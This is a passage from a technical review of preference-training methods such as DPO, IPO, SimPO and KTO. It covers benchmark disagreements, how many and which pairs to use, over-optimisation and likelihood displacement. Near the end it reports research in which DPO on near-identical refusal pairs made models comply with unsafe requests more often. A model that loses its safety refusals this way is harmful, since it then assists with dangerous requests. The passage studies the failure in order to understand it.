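On GSM8K, five methods at 1.5B parameters scored between 38.7% (SimPO) and 58.0% (an online reinforcement learning method). On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the same five scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. SimPO rose from last to second, but the MATH ranking is weak evidence of which method is better, because each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points on 5,000 problems.

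Li also tested the 1.5B models on three benchmarks of science questions and common-sense reasoning. The trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% before training. At 7B, the spread between the averages was 0.7 points. SimPO had the lowest average at both sizes.

Since Li trained the models only on GSM8K problems, these results show that the training had little effect on other tasks. The methods might still perform differently if trained for those tasks. But the results make it harder to interpret a large difference on GSM8K as a general difference in reasoning ability, especially when the answer format accounts for part of the GSM8K difference.

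### Why the studies disagree

The table shows how far SimPO, IPO and ORPO were ahead of DPO in three of the studies. The first three rows give points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and the others on GSM8K.

| Study and set-up | SimPO | IPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B, tuned | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.4 (modified) |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 8B, one epoch | +10.0 | −3.2 | −15.0 |
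| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 8B, three epochs, further tuning | +4.8 | – | – |
| Li, Qwen 1.5B, fixed settings | −11.5 | +2.6 | +4.1 |
| Li, Qwen 7B, required format | +2.0 | −2.5 | – |
| Li, Qwen 7B, flexible scoring | −4.0 | −1.9 | – |

ORPO's results vary the most. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison it scored 22.9%, the same as Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any preference training. That model had already had extensive instruction training, and ORPO's SFT term made it imitate its own best responses, which may have taught it little. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed that term, while Li kept it but tested on mathematics. These results can all be correct because they come from different versions of ORPO or different tasks.

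SimPO's lead in Zhao and colleagues' study may partly reflect a real advantage in that set-up. The model trained on its own responses, labelled by a strong reward model, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues used UltraFeedback responses written by other models. But DPO gained 5.7 points from two more epochs and further tuning, so its first result had understated its performance. The effect of the data is hard to separate from the remaining differences in tuning without running the same hyperparameter search on both data sets.

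Model size is another possible cause. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses mattered more on Llama 8B than on Llama 3B. Li's results partly fit this. KTO, which is pointwise, was 2.1 points ahead of DPO at 1.5B and 3.6 points behind it at 7B. But Li kept the settings fixed, and Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for DPO can change sharply between these sizes. An apparent effect of model size on how the methods compare could therefore arise because the best settings change with size.

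Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, made a much larger comparison, of 17 algorithms over about 3,500 training runs. As Li points out, it covered only one model size, so it can't show whether rankings change with scale. Testing that would require searching over settings at every size and running each method's best settings with several seeds.

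## Experiments on how much data is needed and which pairs to use

The experiments in the last section mostly held the data fixed and changed the loss. Those in this section vary the number of pairs, the prompts they come from, and the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Several found that a few thousand pairs worked as well as about 60,000. But they usually changed something else along with the data, and building a small training set can still require generating and scoring many responses.

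### DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on up to 63,000 pairs

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on up to 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They started from three versions of the model: the pre-trained one, one given SFT on UltraChat, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned release. They tested the results on MT-Bench and 12 academic benchmarks covering reasoning, mathematics, question answering, truthfulness and general knowledge.

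Saeidi and colleagues trained the SFT version on subsets of different sizes. All four methods scored best on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. They suggest that a small amount of preference data is enough because the model has already learned most of what it needs from SFT, but they didn't test this by varying the amount of SFT.

The table gives accuracy on the main academic tests. In cells with two figures, the first is for training after SFT and the second is for training without it.

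| Test | SFT only | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.8 | 30.6 / 36.0 | 31.3 / 19.9 | 34.7 / 42.2 | 27.9 / 34.2 |
| Reasoning, average of seven tests | 66.1 | 68.3 / 70.6 | 67.2 / 70.7 | 68.8 / 71.1 | 67.0 / 69.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 44.8 / 51.2 | 41.4 / 52.3 | 45.9 / 53.0 | 45.1 / 50.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.9 | 59.9 / 63.1 | 59.9 / 62.4 | 59.5 / 62.3 | 59.1 / 62.6 |

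After SFT, KTO led the other methods on everything here except MMLU, where none matched SFT alone. Its lead was substantial only in mathematics. On reasoning it was half a point ahead of DPO, which did better on three of the seven tests. KTO also had the best MT-Bench score in this set-up. With the instruction-tuned model, however, IPO scored 7.60 and KTO and DPO both scored 7.51, a difference too small to mean much on that test.

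Without SFT, DPO and IPO scored lower on MT-Bench than the SFT model, while KTO and CPO scored about the same. CPO's SFT term may explain its result, and KTO's inventors had also found that KTO could work without SFT. DPO and IPO failed mainly at conversation. On most of the academic tests, both did better without SFT than with it, although IPO's GSM8K score collapsed. Many of these tests only check which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can do well on them without being able to hold a conversation.

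The higher scores without SFT are hard to interpret because the comparison leaves out the Mistral model without further training. Preference training may have raised these scores, or SFT on UltraChat may have lowered the others. The same doubt applies to the study's largest effect, on TruthfulQA, where the four methods scored 64–68% starting from the instruction-tuned model, compared with 49.5% after SFT on UltraChat. The overlap between UltraFeedback's prompts and TruthfulQA may also have raised the 64–68% scores.

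### Fewer pairs or fewer updates?

Saeidi and colleagues used the same settings for every method: one epoch, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a β of 0.1 and eight pairs per update. A run on 1,000 pairs therefore made 125 updates and a run on 63,000 pairs made 7,875. If several thousand updates at this learning rate overtrained the model, models trained on small subsets would score higher even if the extra pairs were harmless. Other researchers have seen DPO do best after about a quarter of an epoch, which suggests that the number of updates matters.

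Training on a small subset for many epochs, and separately on the full set with a lower learning rate, would help to separate these explanations. The ranking of the four methods is also less certain because they shared the same settings. KTO's inventors recommend a higher learning rate than DPO's, and IPO did best in later tuned comparisons with a β far below 0.1.

MT-Bench is also a coarse test, so a curve that appears to peak at a few thousand pairs may be flat. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Saeidi and colleagues make the milder claim that the methods often come close to their best performance with smaller subsets. Their evidence supports this better than the claim that more data makes the model worse.

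### When a few hundred pairs did almost nothing

DPO may need more than a few hundred preference pairs, though a few thousand may be enough. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. In each pair, Shakespeare's continuation was the chosen response and one of the model's attempts was the rejected one. They measured quality with chrF, which scores the overlap between short sequences of characters in the generated and original text.

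| Preference data | Pairs | Gain over SFT (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Same sonnets as in SFT | 97 | 0.19 |
| Sonnets not used in SFT | 65 | 0.28 |
| Same unseen sonnets, up to five rejected responses each | 325 | 0 |

Rerunning the SFT model with different sampling seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.28, so all of these gains could be due to chance. They also come from the best of several epochs and were measured on only 12 poems. Using five times as many pairs didn't help when the prompts stayed the same.

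The shortage of pairs may not be the main reason. On a second task, Feng and Yang trained the model to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. Even with 283,000 training examples, adding preference training to SFT raised accuracy only from 89.87% to 90.05%. The preference pairs in that task contain the same information as the SFT labels, so there was little left to learn. Their loss, as they write it, also has no reference model, which makes it closer to CPO's preference term than to standard DPO. The study gives reason not to expect much from a hundred pairs and a very small model, but it doesn't establish how many pairs larger models need.

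### Choosing prompts by preference variance

If a small dataset is enough, the choice of examples matters more. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) choose prompts on which the model's own responses differ clearly in quality. For a simple question such as "Are you an AI assistant?", most responses are about equally good, so a label that picks one of them carries little information. A request for help with hacking may produce anything from a refusal to full instructions, so a label is more informative.

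They sample n responses to a prompt, score each with a reward model r, and convert every difference in reward into a probability of preference. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half:

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Preference variance is 0 when all the responses have the same reward and approaches its maximum of 0.25 when every pair has a clear winner. It differs from the simpler reward gap, which is the best reward minus the worst. If five responses have rewards of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −8, the gap is 10, but the preference variance is 0.10 because only the comparisons with the last response are informative. Rewards of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 have a smaller gap of 8 but a higher preference variance of 0.20, because almost any two responses differ clearly.

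Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. This is only an upper limit, so a high variance doesn't guarantee a large update. Because of the cube root, a variance 1,000 times lower reduces the limit by only a factor of 10.

The proof also averages over pairs of the model's responses without using preference labels. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so the preference variance under them is zero and the theorem implies a gradient of zero, but real DPO gives every labelled pair a weight of 0.5 at that point. A second theorem uses the external reward model instead of the implicit reward, but it adds error terms that can easily exceed 0.25, the highest possible variance. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

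### Did the top 10% really beat the full set?

In their first experiments, Guo and colleagues trained on either the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The model being trained generated the responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. The table shows the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
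|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The half with the highest preference variance came first every time, but its lead over a random half ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points, and the standard errors were between 1 and 2 points. Selection by preference variance also beat selection by reward gap in all six comparisons on two other data sets, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. In Guo and colleagues' results, this second lead was usually larger with the medium-sized reward model than with the smallest, although they say it widened with the smallest.

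The result was more striking on UltraFeedback's original pairs, which Guo and colleagues describe as human-labelled, although GPT-4 supplied the labels. Training Llama 3.1 8B on only the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full set. The Arena-Hard scores were 30.3% and 28.8%. Before this training, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 24.8% and an Arena-Hard score of 21.3%.

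Each lead is within about one or two standard errors. More importantly, the comparison lacks a model trained on a random 10%. Such a model might have done nearly as well, since 10% of UltraFeedback is about 6,000 prompts, which is within the range where Saeidi and colleagues found the best MT-Bench scores without any selection.

The extra updates in the full run are a less likely explanation here than in the Mistral experiments. Guo and colleagues tested checkpoints throughout the full run, and none had a higher length-controlled win rate than the final model. The check is imperfect because the learning rate falls during a run, so it is still relatively high at an early checkpoint.

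The source of the responses may matter as much as the choice of prompts. Training on a random half of the prompts with the model's own responses gave a win rate of 34.9%, compared with 34.3% for only 10% of the prompts, carefully chosen, with responses from other models.

### How bad should the rejected response be?

Developers often pair the best and worst of several sampled responses, as in the SimPO paper's Instruct set-ups. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of sampled responses from 5 to 200 with four Llama and Mistral models and found no steady improvement. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B got worse.

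To find out why, Xiao and colleagues computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 200 rewards for each prompt. They picked the responses whose rewards were closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, and added the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. These seven responses give 21 possible pairs. They trained each of the four models separately on each kind of pair, which produced 84 trained models.

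In most cases the best results came from choosing a response at μ + 2σ and rejecting one at μ − 2σ. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Widening the gap by pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate about 3 points lower. Narrowing the gap by keeping the chosen response at μ + 2σ but rejecting one at μ + σ reduced the win rate to 34.6%.

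Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also be obviously bad, for example garbled, so training on it may do little to correct the mistakes the model normally makes.

The practical version of their method uses the best of all n responses as chosen and the worst of five as rejected. Performance improved as n grew, up to a point. They use the worst of five to approximate μ − 2σ, but if rewards are normally distributed, it is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean. The rejected response's exact position probably matters less than avoiding both extremes.

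### The quality of the chosen response

When the chosen response is much better than the rejected one, it is often a better response overall, so the effect of the gap is easy to confuse with the effect of the chosen response's quality. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They used DPO to train the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, an openly documented model built on Llama, and did each run with three seeds. A large reward model ranked five responses to each prompt by quality.

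In one experiment on about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, the rejected response was always the worst available, while the chosen response was improved from low quality to the best available. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. In a second experiment on the same prompts, the chosen response was always the best available and the rejected response varied. The win rate changed by only 2.9 points, from 33.6% with a high-quality rejected response to 36.5% with the worst.

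The first test also widened the gap each time it improved the chosen response. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more data sets that vary quality and gap more independently:

| Average reward of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
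| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate depended more on the quality of the chosen responses than on the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses added 7.1 or 8.7 points when the gap stayed similar, although the rejected responses necessarily improved as well. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 or 1.4 points.

Pan and colleagues also derived the model that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

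$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, if a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, its probability is multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. Bad responses that almost never appear among the chosen ones already have a chosen-to-rejected ratio near zero, so replacing them with even worse ones changes little. But if the rejected responses closely resemble the chosen ones, the ratio is close to 1 everywhere and the model hardly moves from the reference model.

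This fits the results of Xiao and colleagues, who found that a rejected response at μ + σ was too similar to the chosen one and that widening the gap helped a great deal. The gap was probably already wide enough in most of the data sets that Pan and colleagues built.

Rejected responses matter, even though SFT on the best responses alone reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as DPO with the best and worst responses. DPO was 3.2 points ahead on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval (a test of following checkable instructions) and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. The source of the rejected responses also made a difference. When Pan and colleagues mixed in rejected responses written by the model being trained, as 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change added only 1.9 points.

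### Does a selection rule found with DPO work with IPO and SimPO?

All of these selection experiments used DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of selecting pairs for DPO, IPO and SimPO, again starting from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B.

For every UltraFeedback prompt, 30 models from 12 families wrote a response. A group of 20 small neural networks predicted each response's reward, and their disagreement measured the uncertainty. A selection rule then picked two responses, and a large language model judged them. The result helped train the predictors before the next batch of 64 prompts. The main selection rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random reward for each response from its range of uncertainty and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. This usually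 gives a pair with a wide gap in reward while still trying some uncertain responses.

The table compares DRTS with seven of the other rules by their average gain, in points, over the starting model on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. The second column gives the number of responses the judge must rate per prompt.

| Selection rule | Responses to rate | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
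| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| UltraFeedback (best of four against a random other) | 4 | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| DeltaQwen (Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B) | 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| DeltaUCB (largest plausible gap) | 2 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 2 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
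| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |

Some rules for choosing pairs carry over from DPO to other losses better than others. DeltaQwen needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model's response is better. It was the best rule with DPO but did worse than random pairs with IPO and SimPO. DRTS was best or joint best with IPO and SimPO and close to the best with DPO. But its lead over random pairs shrank from 8.1 points with DPO to 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO, and the standard deviation across SimPO runs with different seeds was also 1.5 points. Its DPO score of 12.7 points may also be somewhat high by chance, because five reruns of the selection process averaged 11.4.

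A poor rule for selecting pairs can also make a model worse. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons favoured responses by small, unreliable models. Training on these pairs with IPO reduced the GSM8K score from 75.8% to almost zero, while training with DPO or SimPO barely changed it.

The data also provide a test of the idea that only the chosen response matters. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, the chosen responses averaged 4.75 with both DRTS and the UltraFeedback rule, but the rejected ones averaged 1.97 with DRTS and 3.81 with the UltraFeedback rule. With DPO, the wider gap in DRTS raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 18.7 points, far more than Pan and colleagues found with the same starting model. With IPO it raised the score by only 2.6 points, and with SimPO the UltraFeedback rule scored 5.4 points higher than DRTS.

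DPO's tuning may explain part of this. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for DPO, 32 for IPO and 96 for SimPO. The best learning rate for IPO and SimPO was 5 × 10⁻⁶, but they tested no rate for DPO between 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. On random pairs, DPO gained only 7.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.5 for IPO and 49.6 for SimPO. These methods were much closer in comparisons that tuned them more equally. A badly tuned DPO might need very clear pairs to learn much, so the large benefit of wide gaps may be specific to this set-up.

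The evidence on quantity is more consistent across methods. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random ones. With IPO and SimPO, both rules also reached their best scores with far fewer pairs than the other selection rules needed. Random pairs did well with these two methods only when there were many of them, which is evidence against a general rule that less data is better.

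### Fewer training pairs or fewer labels

Training on 10% of the pairs cuts training time, but it reduces annotation only if developers select the pairs before labelling them. In the preference variance experiment, every pair already had a label, so the selection did not reduce annotation. In a new project, developers could rank the prompts first and collect labels for only the top 10%. They would still have to generate and score five responses for every prompt in the pool, or about 300,000 responses for UltraFeedback.

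The table sets out what each approach would need for a pool of 60,000 prompts.

| Approach | Pairs for training | Responses to generate | New ratings or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of existing pairs | 6,000 | None | Labels for 6,000 pairs |
| Top 10% by preference variance | 6,000 | 300,000 | Labels for 6,000 pairs |
| Best of 200 against a moderately bad response | 60,000 | 12 million | None, but a reward model scores every response |
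| DRTS, stopping after 10,000 prompts | 10,000 | 300,000 | Ratings of 20,000 responses |
| UltraFeedback rule | 60,000 | 240,000 | Ratings of 240,000 responses |
| DeltaQwen | 60,000 | 120,000 | None |

DRTS offers the clearest saving in labels. It works through the prompts in batches, so developers can stop early, and it needs one-twelfth as many ratings as the UltraFeedback rule. A real project would achieve this saving, but Melikidze and colleagues did not, because they had the judge rate all 30 responses to every prompt in advance so that they could compare the rules.

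The selection method's value depends on who supplies the labels. Generating the responses and rating all of them each took about 600 GPU-hours, and running the selection took 32. Rating only two responses in 30 would cut the rating time to about 40 GPU-hours and the total from roughly 1,230 to 670. With an AI judge, selection therefore saves a little less than half the computing time for the full set of prompts. The saving would be much larger with expensive human experts, but Melikidze and colleagues did not test the method with human labels, which may be less consistent.

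Most of these selection methods also rely on existing preference labels. Preference variance needs a trained reward model. DRTS builds its predictors on top of one, so its result depends on more preference data than its 20,000 ratings. In a specialist field with no good reward model, the first few thousand labels might be needed to train one.

Data other than labels can also run short. The finding that 5–10% of UltraChat was nearly enough concerns SFT examples, and KTO succeeded with few good examples but still relied on keeping all the bad ones.

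## What happens as training moves a model away from its starting point

Preference training can change a model too much, which is one possible reason why a few thousand pairs often worked as well as 60,000 in the experiments on data size. Fixed pairs provide information only about the responses they contain, and a model that has moved far from its reference may mostly write other kinds of responses.

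### Many models fit the same pairs

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 45% each and C 10%. People compared only A and B, and 73% preferred A. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 1, so A must be about 2.7 times as probable as B. The loss doesn't constrain C's probability, so models that give C very different probabilities can fit the labels equally well.

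| Model | A | B | C (unrated) | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| First solution | 66% | 24% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Second solution | 73% | 27% | Almost 0 | 0.22 |
| Third solution | 7% | 3% | 90% | 1.77 |

The third model nearly always gives a response that nobody has rated. An explicit KL penalty would be large for this model, but its DPO loss is the same as the first model's. IPO has the same weakness, because its finite target applies only to the gap between A and B.

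*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every solution that minimises the DPO loss. In this example, the reference model never gives C, and the only label prefers A to B. A model that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, but PPO can't produce it because the KL penalty would be infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be very large instead.

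Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that contradictory labels also leave the probabilities of other responses undetermined. If one person prefers response A to B and another prefers B to A, the DPO loss only requires A and B to have equal log-ratios, and a third response, C, can have any probability. Collecting more pairs doesn't remove the problem, because each pair adds just one condition, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses.

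Training a neural network on one response also changes the probabilities of others, which influences the solution that training reaches. Xu and colleagues tested this using a small network with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of some unrated responses from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept their probabilities low. Rafailov and colleagues trained another small network on a single preference pair with DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), a pairwise loss that falls to zero once the margin reaches a fixed size. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data.

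### Coverage: why offline methods need more from the data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analysed this problem in terms of coverage, which describes how well the data represent the responses a trained model might give. They assumed that the reference model wrote the responses in the data. Coverage then depends on the largest factor by which a model π can make a response more probable than it is under the reference:

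$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\; C$$

Global coverage means that this limit holds for every possible model. Local coverage is weaker and requires the limit to hold only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee anything about the trained model's performance, while local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning.

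In their counter-example for DPO, a small reward error moves most of the probability to a response the reference model never gives. Suppose the reference model gives only responses A and B, and the DPO model's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both. The model still ranks A and B perfectly. But with β = 0.1, that error makes each response's probability too low by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A and B therefore get only 37% of the probability between them, and the other 63% goes to a third response, C. An error of 0.01 would still send about 10% to C.

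Online training is safer because a reward model's scores normally have a limit. If every score lies between −R and R, no model's average reward can exceed the reference model's by more than 2R. The model that maximises the training objective must score at least as high on it as the reference, whose KL penalty is zero, so β times its KL divergence from the reference can't exceed 2R. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 20. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward is the log of a probability ratio, which can grow indefinitely.

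The theorems explain why offline methods might do worse, but not how much worse. Real language models give every response a non-zero probability, so C is always finite, though it may be extremely large. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even the local version of C can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. Their assumption about where the responses came from also fails for UltraFeedback's original pairs, which other models generated.

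There is also some direct evidence that a mismatch between the data and the model harms DPO. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a set of response pairs labelled for helpfulness and safety. After general SFT followed by DPO, 55.4% of the model's responses were safe. Adding SFT on the safe responses in SafeRLHF before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Also removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%.

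### How quality rises and then falls

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run lasted one epoch of about 92,000 preference pairs. At four checkpoints during training and again at the end, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the data set.

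With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Researchers call this over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, and usually attribute it to the model exploiting errors in the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, so Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the preference pairs not fully determining how the model should behave.

When β was low and the model was free to move far from its starting point, the win rate was usually highest after about 25% of the epoch, or roughly 23,000 pairs. It then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. The checkpoints were far apart, so the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later. Each win rate was measured on 256 posts, which gives a standard error of about three points. But the same pattern appeared in many of the runs, and in smaller tests with a Gemma 2 model on Anthropic HH.

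Performance declined less with IPO than with the other two losses, and IPO usually ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. With the 6.9B model, IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. These results support the argument for IPO's finite target better than the toy experiments in the IPO paper did. Model size also mattered, as the 1B model moved furthest from its reference and began to over-optimise almost immediately.

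The results fit a formula that earlier researchers had found for reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, performance is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. This curve has its peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Whatever the constants, a model with a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak already has 85% of the maximum gain, while one with four times that divergence keeps only 61%. Stopping too early therefore costs less than going too far by the same factor. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well and would make overshooting even more costly, so the data support the hump but not this exact formula.

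A developer can't find the peak by checking how well the model ranks preference pairs. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models were better at both. Training loss was equally uninformative, and Mahadik and colleagues later found that validation loss was also a poor guide to DPO's best settings.

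### Why chosen responses can become less probable

During DPO training, the probability of chosen responses often falls along with that of rejected ones. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two. The drop can be a normal part of learning, even though it looks like a malfunction.

One reason has to do with SFT. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses about as probable as the model can make them on average. Almost any later movement then lowers their average log-probability. Rafailov and colleagues express this as

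$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(y_w)\big]\;\approx\;-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\;\le\;0$$

This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the training objective, because it averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. In their experiments, win rates at first rose as the chosen responses became less probable, then fell. Song and colleagues object that the approximation treats chosen responses as typical of the reference model. If the reference model wrote both responses in each pair, the chosen one should be better than typical.

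Their own explanation is that the model generalises from the pairs to better responses that the data don't contain. Suppose three equally probable responses differ only in detail, with B the briefest, A fuller and C the fullest. The data rank A above B. If the model learns to multiply a response's probability by 2.7 for each step up in detail, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 100%, it gives B 9%, A 24% and C 67%. The chosen response, A, has fallen from 33% to 24%, which is an improvement if C is the best answer but harmful if C is merely long-winded.

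Song and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 features. The training pairs covered only 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. Both DPO and online training lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses and raised the log-probability of the best response. In a second test, the responses had no features in common, so the pairs contained no information about the unrated responses. DPO still made the unrated responses more probable on average, whether they were good or bad.

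Length is one feature that models extrapolate from in this way. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the variation in DPO's implicit reward for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. Penalising length changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, so length is not the only feature involved.

### When the lost probability goes to harmful responses

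*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". The paper describes it as benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Both harmful and harmless drops in the preferred answer's probability occurred even in models trained on one prompt with one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, while "Yes" became much more probable. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This drop was harmless because most of the lost probability went to other spellings of the same word, such as "yes".

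A model represents the text so far as a vector, h, and each possible next token has a vector of its own. The more a token's vector points in the same direction as h, the more probable the token is. A DPO update moves h in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Suppose "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 2), where the first number stands for negation and the second for plainness. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), because the shared negation cancels out and leaves only plainness. Moving h in this direction raises the score of "Yes" twice as much as that of "No". These numbers are invented, but Razin and colleagues proved that the mechanism works this way in a simplified model of training.

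For longer responses, they measure the similarity of a pair with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H(y) is the sum of the vectors that the model produces while reading response y, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\big\langle H(y_w),\,H(y_l)\big\rangle-\big\|H(y_w)\big\|^2$$

A high CHES score means that the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses overlap strongly. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more as the scores increased, and it rose for the pairs with the lowest scores. Earlier researchers had suggested the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other as a warning sign, but it did not predict the fall.

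In the most worrying result, DPO made models refuse unsafe requests less often, even though they were being trained to refuse them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two responses to every request, and refusals were preferred over compliance. After training, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another, and probability shifted from refusals in general to compliance.

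This set-up is unusual because most preference data don't consist of nearly identical refusals. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, where displacement is probably often benign. But a developer who uses a model's own responses to make an already cautious model safer could easily create such data.

### DPO-Positive and filtering similar pairs

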